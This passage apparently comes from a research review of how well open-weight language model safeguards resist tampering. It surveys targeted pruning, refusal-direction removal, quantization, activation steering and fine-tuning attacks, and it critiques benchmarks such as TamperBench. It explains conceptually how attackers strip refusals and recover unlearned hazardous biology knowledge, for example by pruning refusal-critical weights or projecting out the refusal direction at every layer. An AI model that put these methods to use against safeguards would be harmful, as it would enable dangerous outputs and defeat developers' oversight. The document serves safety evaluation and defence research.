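Wei and colleagues deleted less than 3% of the weights, choosing those important for refusal but sparing those needed for other tasks. This raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. When they deleted the weights most important for refusal without sparing those needed for other tasks, accuracy fell to about 35%.

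They also removed low-rank components, with an edit that resembles abliteration:

*W*′ = *W* − (*I* − Πᵘ)Πˢ*W*

Πˢ projects a layer's output onto the directions that matter most for refusals, and *I* − Πᵘ then excludes any part that ordinary answers need. This edit can remove dozens of directions, while abliteration removes one. Removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 components was enough to undo most refusals. One version reached an attack success rate of 71% in normal use with no loss of accuracy. Wei and colleagues used a phrase-matching judge, so these are rates of non-refusal.

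Later attacks on ordinary models delete far less. *NeuroStrike* (2025) raised the average success rate from 12.1% to 76.9% by removing about 0.4% of neurons, the individual units in a layer. *CircuitBreak* (Ying, Yang and Li, 2026) chose neurons one at a time and rescored the rest after each choice, because neurons may matter jointly. Across ten models, the search stopped after 29 to 150 neurons, and success on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 7.35% to 87.54%. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect from changing one neuron's activation at run time.

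A defence that distorts gradients might interfere with some of these methods, since the importance score above uses a gradient. An attacker could easily get around this defence by using Wanda, another score that Wei and colleagues used. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the size of the activations that reach it, so it needs no gradient.

### Pruning models that have unlearned

Pruning can also bring back knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) deleted small sets of weights from three versions of the chat model Zephyr-7B. Two versions had been trained with the unlearning methods RMU and NPO, and the third with DPO, used here as ordinary refusal training on the same subjects. Before any of these safeguards, Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions.

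| Safeguard | Weights deleted | WMDP biology before pruning | WMDP biology after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.9% | 29.9% | 54.0% |
| NPO | 2.0% | 29.5% | 40.4% |
| DPO | 2.4% | 27.9% | 50.4% |

Pruning restored about 70% of the accuracy that RMU had removed and lowered the RMU model's MMLU score by less than a point. Deleting weights is very unlikely to teach a model biology, so most of this knowledge must have remained in the model. Pruning is better evidence of this than fine-tuning, which could have supplied some of the answers.

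*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) tested six tampering attacks, including Wanda pruning, on unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including TAR and RepNoise. The strongest of the six raised TAR's WMDP biology score from 28% to 36%, so pruning can't have raised it above 36%. RepNoise reached 65%, but fine-tuning attacks were the most effective overall, so that figure doesn't show how much pruning alone would have achieved.

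In tests by Che and colleagues, the TAR model scored 0.12 out of 1 on MT-Bench, a benchmark of written answers, compared with 0.78 for the original model. They report that it often struggled with basic fluency, and they consider its robustness unremarkable for that reason. TAR's result is also less impressive because the pruning was fairly generic. Łucki and colleagues deleted weights chosen specifically to undo unlearning, but nobody in these studies tried that on TAR.

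### Quantization

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits so that a model takes up less memory. People do this all the time to run models on cheaper hardware, so it can weaken a safeguard even when nobody means to attack it. A common method rounds each weight *w* in a group to a multiple of a step size Δ:

*Q*(*w*) = Δ × round(*w*/Δ), with Δ = max|*w*| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

where *N* is the number of bits. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8. With 4 bits, Δ is 0.1. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.23 to 0.21, both values round to 0.2, and quantization has erased the change. With 8 bits, Δ is 0.00625, so the two values round to 0.23125 and 0.2125 and most of the change survives.

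*QUAIL* (2026) explains the effect in terms of buckets, the ranges of values that round to the same number. If a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere in its bucket, a change of size δ smaller than the bucket's width Δ leaves it in the same bucket with probability 1 − δ/Δ. In the 4-bit example, that is 1 − 0.02/0.1, or 80%. If most of the changes made by unlearning are lost in rounding, the rounded model is close to a rounded copy of the original.

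In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning methods that include a term to preserve general ability, using news articles and the Harry Potter books as the material to forget. The models kept 21% of that knowledge on average at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Developers typically use small learning rates for unlearning to avoid damaging the model, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes the weight changes small enough for quantization to round away. Larger learning rates made the unlearning more robust to quantization but put general ability at risk.

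Quantization doesn't always restore unlearned knowledge. *DurableUn* (2026) tested seven unlearning methods and found that 8-bit quantization restored nothing, while 4-bit quantization restored a great deal where the model had really forgotten. Those experiments used a 4-bit model with a separate LoRA adapter, and merging the adapter into the weights first changed the result. Quantization only slightly affected the method in *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) in one model and didn't weaken it in two others. The method in *KUDA* (2026) also remained effective on WMDP at 4 and 8 bits.

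*RepSelect* (2026) is the most relevant of these to tamper resistance because it introduces a method designed to withstand relearning and also tests it against fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B with the WMDP biology material, quantization raised the model's probability of answering correctly by at most 0.1 points. Fine-tuning on related hazardous text was a stronger attack than quantization for every method compared.

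### Which edits have been tried on tamper-resistant models

Abliteration is the only direct weight edit with detailed results on several fine-tuning defences. Even a broad benchmark such as TamperBench can leave out direct edits. Hossain and colleagues describe its attacks as fine-tuning in weight space and attacks on internal representations, neither of which includes direct weight edits.

| Edit | Tried on models trained to resist fine-tuning or relearning | Tried on other models |
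|---|---|---|
| Projecting out the refusal direction | SEAM, TAR, RepNoise and Vaccine (Kuo and colleagues); Booster (Brugere and colleagues) | 13 chat models (Arditi and colleagues) |
| Generic pruning | TAR and RepNoise (Che and colleagues) | Other unlearned and refusal-trained models (Che and colleagues) |
| Pruning aimed at the safeguard | No results in these studies | Llama-2-chat (Wei and colleagues); RMU, NPO and DPO (Łucki and colleagues); many newer chat models |
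| Removing low-rank components | No results in these studies | Llama-2-chat (Wei and colleagues) |
| Quantization | *RepSelect* | Many unlearned models (Zhang and colleagues and others) |

The most useful missing test is probably targeted neuron removal on TAR's refusal model. If TAR has spread refusal across more of the network, an attacker should have to delete far more than the 29 to 150 neurons that were enough for ordinary models, and this should damage general ability more. If deleting a similar number still works, TAR's relative success against abliteration probably comes from something narrower, such as making the refusal direction harder to estimate.

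Developers could learn a lot about how quantization affects a defense without running an attack. They have both the original and the defended weights, so they can count how many of their changes would disappear when the weights are rounded to 4 bits. TAR and SEAM were not designed to keep those changes larger than a rounding step.

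## Does the resistance hold when only the activations are changed?

Someone running a downloaded model can change its activations without changing its weights. TAR and SEAM have no mechanism aimed at this, and the available tests suggest that activation changes often break refusals trained to survive fine-tuning. But there is less evidence than for direct weight edits, and two results point the other way. A small model with safety built into its pretraining kept most of its refusals, and in TamperBench an attack on embeddings did less harm than fine-tuning.

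### How activation steering works

*From Weights to Activations* (2026) breaks activation steering into three steps. The user picks a concept, computes a vector that represents it in the model's activations, and adds that vector at chosen layers while the model writes its answer. An early method took the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Later methods average over many examples to get a more reliable vector. Researchers find the refusal direction in much the same way.

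An attacker can use the refusal direction *r* in two ways. If *h* is a token's residual-stream vector, the options are

subtraction: *h*′ = *h* − *mr*

removal: *h*′ = *h* − *r*(*r*ᵀ*h*)

Subtraction moves every activation by the same distance *m* along *r*, while removal deletes whatever component along *r* each activation has. Suppose a harmful prompt has a component of 3 along *r* and a harmless one has 0.5. Subtracting 3*r* brings the harmful prompt to 0 but pushes the harmless one to −2.5, which may be well outside the model's normal range. Removal brings both to 0. When Arditi and colleagues measured how well models still predicted text, removal looked more precise than adding or subtracting a vector.

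### The same change written as weights

Removing *r* from the activations at every point in the residual stream has exactly the same effect as projecting *r* out of every matrix that writes to the stream. To see why, let *P* = *I* − *rr*ᵀ, which removes the component along *r*, and compare two copies of a model. Copy A keeps its original weights, and its code applies *P* to the stream after the embedding and after every block. Copy B runs normally, but with each matrix *W* that writes to the stream replaced by *PW* and each output bias *b* replaced by *Pb*.

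1. Copy A looks up a token's embedding *e* and projects it, which gives *Pe*. The edited embedding matrix in copy B gives *Pe* directly.
2. Suppose both copies have the same stream *h* before some block, with no component along *r*, so that *Ph* = *h*. The block receives the same input in both copies. If its unedited output is *f*(*h*), then copy A ends up with *P*(*h* + *f*(*h*)) = *h* + *Pf*(*h*). Copy B adds *Pf*(*h*) to *h* and gets the same result.
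3. The streams still match and still have no component along *r*, so the argument applies to the next block, and so on to the final probabilities.

For example, take *r* = (0.6, 0.8), *h* = (4, −3) and a block output of (5, 0). Copy A adds the block output to *h* to get (9, −3), which has a component of 3 along *r*, and removing that component leaves (7.2, −5.4). Copy B projects the block output first, to (3.2, −2.4), and adding that to *h* also gives (7.2, −5.4).

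The proof requires each block to add its output straight to the stream, so it doesn't cover models that normalize the output first. Run-time removal still works fully in those models because it acts on the stream after the addition. The weight edit also has to cover every layer. Kuo and colleagues edited one layer at a time, so other layers could still write along *r*. Their results for SEAM and TAR therefore don't establish how those models would behave if an attacker removed *r* from every layer.

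Adding a constant vector is even easier to rewrite. Many layers compute *Wx* + *b*, where the bias *b* is a list of numbers stored with the weights, and

(*Wx* + *b*) + *mv* = *Wx* + (*b* + *mv*)

The steering vector has simply become part of the bias. Llama models have no biases in these layers, so an attacker would have to add one, which takes 4,096 numbers per layer in an 8B model. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use this identity to describe steering, LoRA and fine-tuning in one formula. In each case the layer's output changes by

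Δ*h* = Δ*W x* + Δ*b*

LoRA sets Δ*W* to *BA* and leaves the bias unchanged, so what it adds to a layer's output depends on the input *x*, whereas a steering vector changes only the bias, by Δ*b*, and adds the same vector for every input.

Code that runs alongside the model can add the vector selectively, for instance only while the model reads the prompt or only when the request is harmful, which a fixed bias cannot do. Activation changes can also imitate much of what fine-tuning does. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) trained changes to the outputs of a model's blocks and came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full-parameter fine-tuning, while training only 0.04% as many parameters. The paper's theory is an approximation for small changes and may fail for large ones.

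These equivalences make a claim to resist "changes to the weights" hard to interpret. An attacker can remove *r* from the activations with a few lines of code, which changes no weights, or save the projected matrices of Llama 3 8B, which changes almost 3 billion. Both attacks give the same probabilities for every prompt, but the claim covers only the second. A claim about fine-tuning avoids this ambiguity because it specifies how the attacker looks for new weights.

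Defenders can use the same equivalence. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) strengthens refusal with a rank-one edit to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, which makes a steering effect permanent.

### Tests that involve no training

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, from an ICML 2026 workshop, tests three open-weight models against attacks that need no training. The models are Qwen3.5-9B; SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, whose developers built safety into its pretraining; and a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a self-destructive safeguard, the same general approach as SEAM. One family of attacks uses text, combining a malicious system prompt with prefilling. The other removes refusal from the model's internal representations.

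The study's abstract reports "substantial increases in harmful response rates" and concludes that safeguards meant to resist harmful fine-tuning remain brittle. This supports the view that resistance to fine-tuning doesn't extend to attacks that need less compute. But the abstract draws one conclusion about both families of attack and all three models, so it is weak evidence about any particular combination, such as SafeLM with refusal removed.

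More detailed results on safety pretraining look better for the defender. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) removed a direction from the activations of ten models at run time. Six were 1.7B models that appear to come from the same project as SafeLM, each trained with a different mix of safety measures. They tested every model on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, with and without the direction removed.

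The model trained with all the safety measures still refused most harmful prompts, and its refusals fell the least of the six. Another version, trained on filtered and rewritten text without example refusals or safety tags, started with the most refusals but lost many of them. Among the widely used models in the test, Llama-3.3-70B lost more refusals than GLM-4, and Qwen3-14B lost none. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining several measures spreads the safety signal across the model's representations, so that removing one direction does less damage.

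A model that withstood the attack, such as Qwen3, might not withstand the removal of a better-chosen direction. The attack first subtracted each group's average from that group's activations, then took the direction in which the combined data varied most. Suppose the harmful prompts have values of 4 and 6 along some direction and the harmless ones have 0 and 2. After the subtraction, both groups have values of −1 and 1, so the gap between their averages is gone. Arditi and colleagues define the refusal direction by that gap. The attack still weakened several models, so the direction it found evidently had some effect on refusal.

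The measurements are also fairly coarse. With 50 harmful prompts, each answer changes the result by two percentage points, and the study gives no error bars. Its main judge, ChatGPT-5, agreed closely with human labels on a small sample, but it only classified whether the model had refused, not whether answers were harmful or useful.

### Attacks that search for the best change

Steering normally uses one vector for every request. An attacker can also search for a change that makes a particular answer more likely. In an embedding attack, the attacker adds extra vectors to the prompt at the point where the model turns tokens into numbers, and adjusts them by gradient descent. These vectors don't have to match any real token. A latent perturbation attack does something similar deeper in the model, by adding a vector δ to the activations *h* at some layer:

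minimize −log *p*(harmful answer | prompt, *h* + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This has the same form as the search for adversarial images, but it changes activations instead of pixels. The limit ε keeps the activations fairly close to their normal values, because a very large change may stop the model from writing a coherent answer.

Since these attacks use gradients, a defence that spoils gradients might affect them too. For a layer *y* = *Wx*, let *g* be the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to *y*. Then

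gradient for *W* = *gx*ᵀ

gradient for *x* = *W*ᵀ*g*

Fine-tuning uses the first of these and an activation attack uses the second. Both contain *g*, so TAR could disturb either search by making *g* extremely large. An attacker can avoid this by keeping the gradient's direction and choosing the step size separately.

SEAM's self-destruct mechanism does not protect against activation attacks, because it damages the model only when harmful training changes the weights. An activation attack leaves the weights fixed, and the attacker can remove the added vectors before asking an ordinary question. SEAM's other loss terms might still make effective vectors harder to find.

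Hossain and colleagues included an embedding attack in TamperBench, and it was comparatively weak on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Harmful fine-tuning was much more effective, with mean StrongREJECT scores of 0.82 for the full-parameter version and 0.81 for LoRA. This suggests that not every change to the activations easily defeats a safeguard.

The comparison favoured fine-tuning, however, because only the fine-tuning attacks had a 40-trial search for good settings. The embedding attack used one fixed configuration from earlier work by Schwinn and Geisler, because each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. The result is therefore good evidence that embedding attacks are inefficient for an attacker, but weaker evidence that models resist them. It also provides little evidence about steering, because the embedding attack was the only one of the nine that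 acted on activations, and it doesn't use the refusal direction.

Activation attacks can be useful to evaluators even if few attackers would choose them. Che and colleagues count them as tampering and note that any set of test prompts gives only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. Changing the model's internals is another way to look for its worst behaviour. In *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, Casper (2025) argues from the wider literature that tampering draws out harmful capabilities better than prompts do.

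### What steering costs in fluency and ability

Strong steering can make a model incoherent. Xu and colleagues separate this damage from the intended effect with two measures. For each prompt they take a pair of matched answers, one that shows the target trait, with probability *p*₊, and one that shows its opposite, with probability *p*₋:

preference = log(*p*₊ / *p*₋)

utility = log[(*p*₊ + *p*₋) / (1 − *p*₊ − *p*₋)]

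As a toy example, suppose steering raises *p*₊ from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers *p*₋ from 0.4 to 0.01. Preference rises from −1.4 to 3.0, so the model now strongly favours the trait. But utility falls from 0 to −1.3, because the probability of answers outside the pair rises from 50% to 79%. This method counts those answers as off topic, incoherent or otherwise wrong for the task.

Xu and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B and found that preference rose roughly in proportion to steering strength at first, then levelled off. Utility was highest with almost no steering and fell as the strength grew. Scaling up LoRA and ordinary weight updates gave similar curves, so the trade-off is not limited to steering. They suggest that strong changes push activations out of the region the model learned to handle in training. The traits they tested included power-seeking and psychopathy but not refusal,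 so the size of the effect could be different for refusal.

Removing the refusal direction seems to do much less damage than strong steering. The full weight edit is equivalent to removing the direction at run time, so the small MMLU changes that Arditi and colleagues measured apply to both. On GSM8K, a math benchmark, Llama-3 70B scored 91.2% before the edit and 90.8% after it. TruthfulQA scores dropped, but nearly all the other differences were small enough to be noise. The exceptions were in Qwen 7B and Yi 34B.

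An attacker can also switch a run-time change off between requests. General benchmarks with steering left on may therefore overstate its cost.

### Are these attacks outside the defences' scope?

Developers of fine-tuning defences can reply that they never claimed to stop steering. Tamirisa and colleagues focus on attacks that fine-tune the weights, and Qi and colleagues describe the goal of this whole line of work as withstanding weight changes made "via fine-tuning".

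Resistance to fine-tuning addresses a real risk by itself when the attacker can't change the activations. For example, a company might let customers fine-tune a model by uploading data, then run the result on its own servers, where customers can't add a vector to the residual stream. Steering results also neither support nor refute a narrow research claim, such as resistance to 1,000 steps of full-parameter fine-tuning.

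It mostly works for accidents too, since an honest user has no reason to remove refusals. However, *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a shared vector for a harmless trait such as formatting can secretly weaken refusal.

The reply is much weaker when a developer uses the defence to argue that a model is safe to release, because anyone who downloads the weights also controls the code that runs them. Kuo and colleagues' argument for testing abliteration applies equally to removing the same direction at run time. TAR's limit on the attacker's compute doesn't exclude steering, because removing a known direction takes little more compute than running the model. The attacker can also save the same change as new weights, which weakens the case for excluding steering on the grounds that it leaves the weights unchanged.

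*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends that developers test a model against attacks on its prompts, representations and weights before releasing it. For refusal, the representation test adds little work because it needs no training. In models without the extra normalization, it also shows how a published copy would behave if someone had projected the same direction out of all its matrices.

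## Do the different attacks expose one weakness or several?

The attacks seem to expose several overlapping weaknesses. Most attacks work on models with no special protection against tampering, so on those models one success is a fair sign that others will succeed. Surviving one attack is a much weaker sign that a model will survive others. SEAM withstood harmful fine-tuning, with and without LoRA, but failed against abliteration. TAR's biosecurity model resisted most of the full-parameter attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues ran, but neither of the LoRA attacks.

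The answer determines how much testing a defence needs. If resistance to full-parameter fine-tuning predicted resistance to the other attacks, a developer could test against that alone. If it doesn't, each kind of attack needs its own test, and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* is right to call resistance to harmful fine-tuning alone an incomplete idea of tamper resistance.

### Nine attacks on 21 models

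In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, 16 of which have no added defence. Eight of the nine attacks are forms of fine-tuning. Two of these use harmless text to imitate an accident, and the other six draw on the same collection of harmful questions and answers. Three of those six are versions of jailbreak-tuning, which adds a fixed framing to every harmful example so that the model learns to comply when it sees that framing.

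| Attack with harmful data | Weights trained | Mean StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | LoRA | 0.84 |
| Ordinary harmful fine-tuning | All | 0.82 |
| Ordinary harmful fine-tuning | LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | LoRA | 0.79 |
| Harmful fine-tuning in French | All | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style | LoRA | 0.76 |

For each model and attack, the score comes from the most harmful of 40 trials that kept at least 90% of the model's MMLU-Pro score.

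Switching from full-parameter fine-tuning to LoRA changed the mean by only 0.01, while translating the data into French changed it by 0.06 and different framings moved the LoRA scores by up to 0.08. On these mostly undefended models, the wording of the training data mattered more than which weights the attacker trained. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, allowing two more optimizers did not produce a stronger LoRA attack, but increasing the harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.7.

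Equal mean scores don't show that the same models resist both kinds of attack, since each kind could succeed on a different half of the models. But that is unlikely among the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, because nearly all the malicious attacks worked about as well as the most harmful one. These models' average score across the attacks was 0.82 to 0.85, and their worst score was 0.86 to 0.90.

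The defended models are more informative. One was trained with CRL, which makes the activations for harmful prompts similar, so that the model can't tell the prompts apart well enough to answer in detail. After harmless fine-tuning, its average score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After malicious fine-tuning, both averaged 0.85. CRL's resistance to accidental harm therefore didn't predict its resistance to deliberate attacks.

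TAR did better, but it seems to have made some of these attacks much less effective than others. The released model's worst score was about 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. It still refused an average of 38% of harmful requests across the malicious attacks, compared with 10% for the undefended model. A refusal scores 0, so TAR's average score can't have been above 0.62, which is at least 0.14 below its worst score. For the undefended model, the gap between the average and worst scores was 0.03.

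Some of TAR's advantage probably comes from the model being less capable. Before any attack, it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Formatting explains part of the low score, since 22% of TAR's answers did not contain the letter that the question asked for. But when Hossain and colleagues had a language model grade the full answers, the score rose only to 24%. The 10% limit on lost ability is relative to each model's starting score, so an attack on TAR could stay within that limit and leave the model at about 16%, on a test where guessing gives roughly 10%. Even a successful attacker would therefore get a poor model.

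TamperBench can say little about attacks other than fine-tuning, because it includes only one.

### Weakened attacks change the verdict

Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defences themselves, each on three models. Four of them (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left average harmfulness across the full set of attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut MMLU-Pro scores on the Llama models to between 7% and 9%, yet average harmfulness was still at least 0.70. Their version of TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

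Several of these defences were designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues built a weakened LoRA attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. At 16 examples a step, the model trains on at most about 1,000 examples, of which about 20 are harmful. The researchers then searched for the defence settings that worked best against this attack.

The defences look much better against the weakened attack. With tuned settings, Booster lowered the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama-3-8B base model. A version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but this is weak evidence about TAR itself because this version simulates one step of fine-tuning during training, while the original simulates 64. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every defence, tuned or not.

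The same defence can therefore look excellent or useless even when the parameterization stays the same. Booster's result on Qwen3-8B could matter to a company that lets customers upload training data, because a malicious customer might hide a few harmful examples among many harmless ones. But someone who has downloaded the weights has no reason to dilute the data or stop after 64 steps. The weakened test also favoured the defence, because the researchers chose the defence settings using the same kind of attack they then used for scoring.

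### Three components explain most of the variation

Che and colleagues tested more directly whether success with one attack correlates with success with another. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model from each training run. Adding the public TAR model gave them 65 models meant to have lost hazardous biology knowledge. They ran 11 attacks on each model, five of which used only prompts. The other six changed the model by perturbing its embeddings, perturbing activations at a deeper layer, pruning, fine-tuning with LoRA on harmless text, fine-tuning with LoRA on biology text, or fine-tuning all the weights on biology text.

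The results form a table with 65 rows and 11 columns:

*A*ᵢⱼ = points of WMDP accuracy that model *i* gains under attack *j*

Che and colleagues analysed this table with principal component analysis, which finds a few combinations of the columns that account for most of the differences between rows. Three components explained 89% of the variation. If the 11 attacks were unrelated and varied equally, three components would explain little more than 27%. A single component would explain all of the variation if the results for every attack rose and fell together. Che and colleagues concluded that resistance lies in a low-dimensional space, and they suggest that different attacks exploit related mechanisms.

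The attacks clearly share some structure, but it has three dimensions rather than one. The leading component separates fine-tuning on biology text from all the other attacks. Even the LoRA and full-parameter versions differed from each other more than the prompt attacks differed from the attacks on activations. Correlations among the prompt attacks ranged from 0.78 to 0.97, while those among the tampering attacks varied more and were generally weaker. According to the paper's appendix, this suggests that tampering attacks work through different mechanisms from prompt attacks, which is slightly at odds with the conclusion in the main text.

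The 89% also depends on how the columns are scaled. Che and colleagues centred the data but do not mention rescaling it, so attacks with large gains count for more. On the model trained with representation rerouting (RR), for example, the best prompt attack raised WMDP accuracy from 26% to 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. A few fine-tuning columns could therefore account for most of the variation, and three components would be enough to describe them even if the smaller columns were unrelated.

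The 65 models aren't independent, because 64 of them come from eight training runs. A version saved early in a run may have lost little knowledge, which leaves little for any attack to restore. This alone makes the results of different attacks correlate across models. Che and colleagues partly correct for this correlation by giving more weight to models that unlearned well.

Nine versions of the same Llama model, eight of which had been trained to refuse harmful requests, showed a similar pattern. Three components explained 96% of the variation among them. Although it looks stronger, this result is less surprising than the earlier one, because data from nine models can have at most eight components after centring.

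### How a defence can still fail against one attack

The weights in this analysis matter a great deal for TAR. Che and colleagues weight each model by an unlearning score:

score = (WMDP accuracy lost − general ability lost) / (original WMDP accuracy − 25%)

The score is the number of points a model loses on WMDP minus the points it loses in general ability, divided by the original model's WMDP margin above chance. The original model scores 0, and a perfect method would score 1. General ability is a weighted average, with half the weight on MT-Bench and a quarter on each of two multiple-choice tests. The best TAR model tested lost 42 points on WMDP but also 38 points of general ability. Dividing the 4-point difference by the original model's 45-point margin gives a score of 0.09, about a tenth of RR's 0.96.

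Yet TAR behaved most differently under fine-tuning. Among the other methods, those that kept the model useful lost more than 30 points of their unlearning to brief fine-tuning attacks. The paper reports that only one in nine fine-tuning attacks on TAR gained more than 10 points, although its summary table lists the largest gain as 8. An analysis of useful models can reasonably give little weight to a damaged one, but it then provides little evidence about whether defences trained against fine-tuning have unusual gaps.

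For example, suppose ten models face a full-parameter attack and a LoRA attack. Nine are ordinary models, and each gains the same from both attacks: 0 points for the first model, 5 for the second, and so on up to 40. The tenth has a defence, and gains 0 points from the full-parameter attack and 40 from LoRA. One component then explains 81% of the variation. If the defended model counts a tenth as much as each of the others, the figure rises to 96%. The two attacks now look almost interchangeable, even though LoRA completely defeats the defence and the full-parameter attack fails against it.

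Training a model to resist one attack is likely to break any earlier correlation between that attack's success rate and those of other attacks, because it lowers the first without necessarily lowering the rest. Correlations among ordinary models are therefore a poor basis for skipping a test on a model trained to resist tampering.

### Predicting unseen prompt attacks

Tampering tests can also help judge models whose weights stay private, if they reveal how a model would respond to prompts nobody has thought of yet. Che and colleagues tested this by treating their prompt attacks as unseen. On 64 of the 65 unlearned models, the better of the LoRA and full-parameter attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. It matched or beat a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65.

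Fine-tuning is therefore useful as a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve, but it was less useful for ranking models. Pruning, harmless fine-tuning and activation attacks tracked the success of the prompt attacks better, although only pruning and harmless fine-tuning still clearly did so with the Institute's attack. Adding tampering results to a statistical model with four predictors modestly improved its correlation with the worst prompt attack, from 0.77 to 0.83. Predictions were also weak when the researchers moved from WMDP to the Institute's own test of biology capabilities.

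A model's resistance to prompts doesn't predict its resistance to tampering, so the estimate works in one direction only. Prompts gained almost nothing against RR, while tampering gained 40 points. Fine-tuning may also stop giving a cautious estimate of vulnerability to prompts when a model has been trained specifically to resist fine-tuning. For example, changing the prompt format gained more against the first released TAR model than most of the original full-parameter attacks did.

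### How many steps a defence survives

Most studies score a model before and after an attack. Two defences can end with the same score even if one failed after 50 steps and the other after 400. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, propose a measure that keeps this difference. They test the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and compute

tamper resistance integral = ∫ safety(*t*) × capability(*t*) d*t*

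where *t* is the training step. Safety is 1 minus accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, and capability is average accuracy on three general tests. The published values all lie between 0 and 1, so they are evidently averages over the run.

Suppose two models keep a capability of 0.6 throughout a 500-step run, and safety drops from 0.75 to 0.35 when the defence fails. If the defence fails at step 400, the average product of capability and safety is 0.6 × (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.35) = 0.40. If it fails at step 50, the average is 0.23. Both models end at 0.21, so they would score the same on a test at the end.

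Dahlgren and Muhamed applied the measure to 11 models, and TAR came last, with a score of 0.145 in their table and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety was high, at 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. That safety value means TAR answered about 8% of the WMDP questions correctly, while guessing would give 25%. TAR's apparent safety here is therefore partly a failure to give usable answers, which can push a model's score that far below chance and fits the formatting failures in TamperBench.

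The rest of the ranking is hard to interpret as a ranking of defences. An undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316, and a Llama 3 8B trained to resist perturbed activations scored 0.321. Changing only the attack's batch size moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than four times the difference between the two models. The measure also doesn't subtract what a model knew at the start. A model that never learned much biology gets a high safety value without resisting the attack, which might explain why Qwen3 1.7B did better than the larger Qwen3 4B.

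The four attacks in this study differ only in their training data, and all of them change every weight. The models' ranking stayed fairly stable across the four, so within full-parameter fine-tuning, results on one dataset may predict results on another reasonably well. The study includes no LoRA attack, weight edit or steering, so it is unknown from this study whether the ranking would hold for those attacks.

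Developers' claims and outside tests also disagree most about the number of steps. According to Casper and colleagues, papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while outside testers have found resistance to several hundred steps at most. Part of this gap comes from the units, since 10,000 examples take only 625 steps at 16 examples a step. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison but give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger than the original wording supports. Units can't explain the whole gap, though, because an early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps.

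Even a defence that really survived thousands of fine-tuning steps might not cost an attacker much. Casper and colleagues note that an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether finding suitable training data would be a bigger obstacle.

### Tests that developers leave out

Casper and colleagues found no tampering tests in the technical reports for most leading open-weight models. OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only such model they knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They warn that without common tests, developers may have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well on whatever evaluation those developers choose.

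Research on defences also has gaps, because most of it tests fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues list other changes that can weaken safeguards, including low-rank edits, quantization, model merging (combining the weights of several models) and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). They say that researchers had not yet studied these threats adversarially alongside tamper-resistant training. That is now partly out of date, since Kuo and colleagues have run abliteration, a low-rank edit, against several defences.

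Nobody can run every attack with every setting on every model, and Casper and colleagues point out that researchers don't yet know which tests are redundant. In regressions by Che and colleagues, the best sets of predictors usually combined attacks from different families. A developer with a limited budget would therefore probably learn more from one well-tuned attack of each kind than from 26 variations on fine-tuning.

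## Can resistance survive a change of parameterization in principle?

Tests cover only the attacks that someone has tried, so researchers have also looked for mathematical limits on what a defence could achieve. Many different sets of weights compute the same function, and some are much easier to train than others. If a defence works only by choosing a set that is hard to train, an attacker can switch to an easier one without changing what the model does. The existing proofs establish less about defences such as TAR, which also change the function.

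### Two sets of weights for one function

The smallest example is a model with two weights:

*f*(*x*) = *w*₂*w*₁*x*

Suppose the only training example is *x* = 1 with target *y* = 1, and the loss is ½(*f*(*x*) − *y*)². The weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) = (1, 1) and (1000, 0.001) both give *f*(*x*) = *x* for every input, so both have zero loss and no test of the model's outputs can distinguish them.

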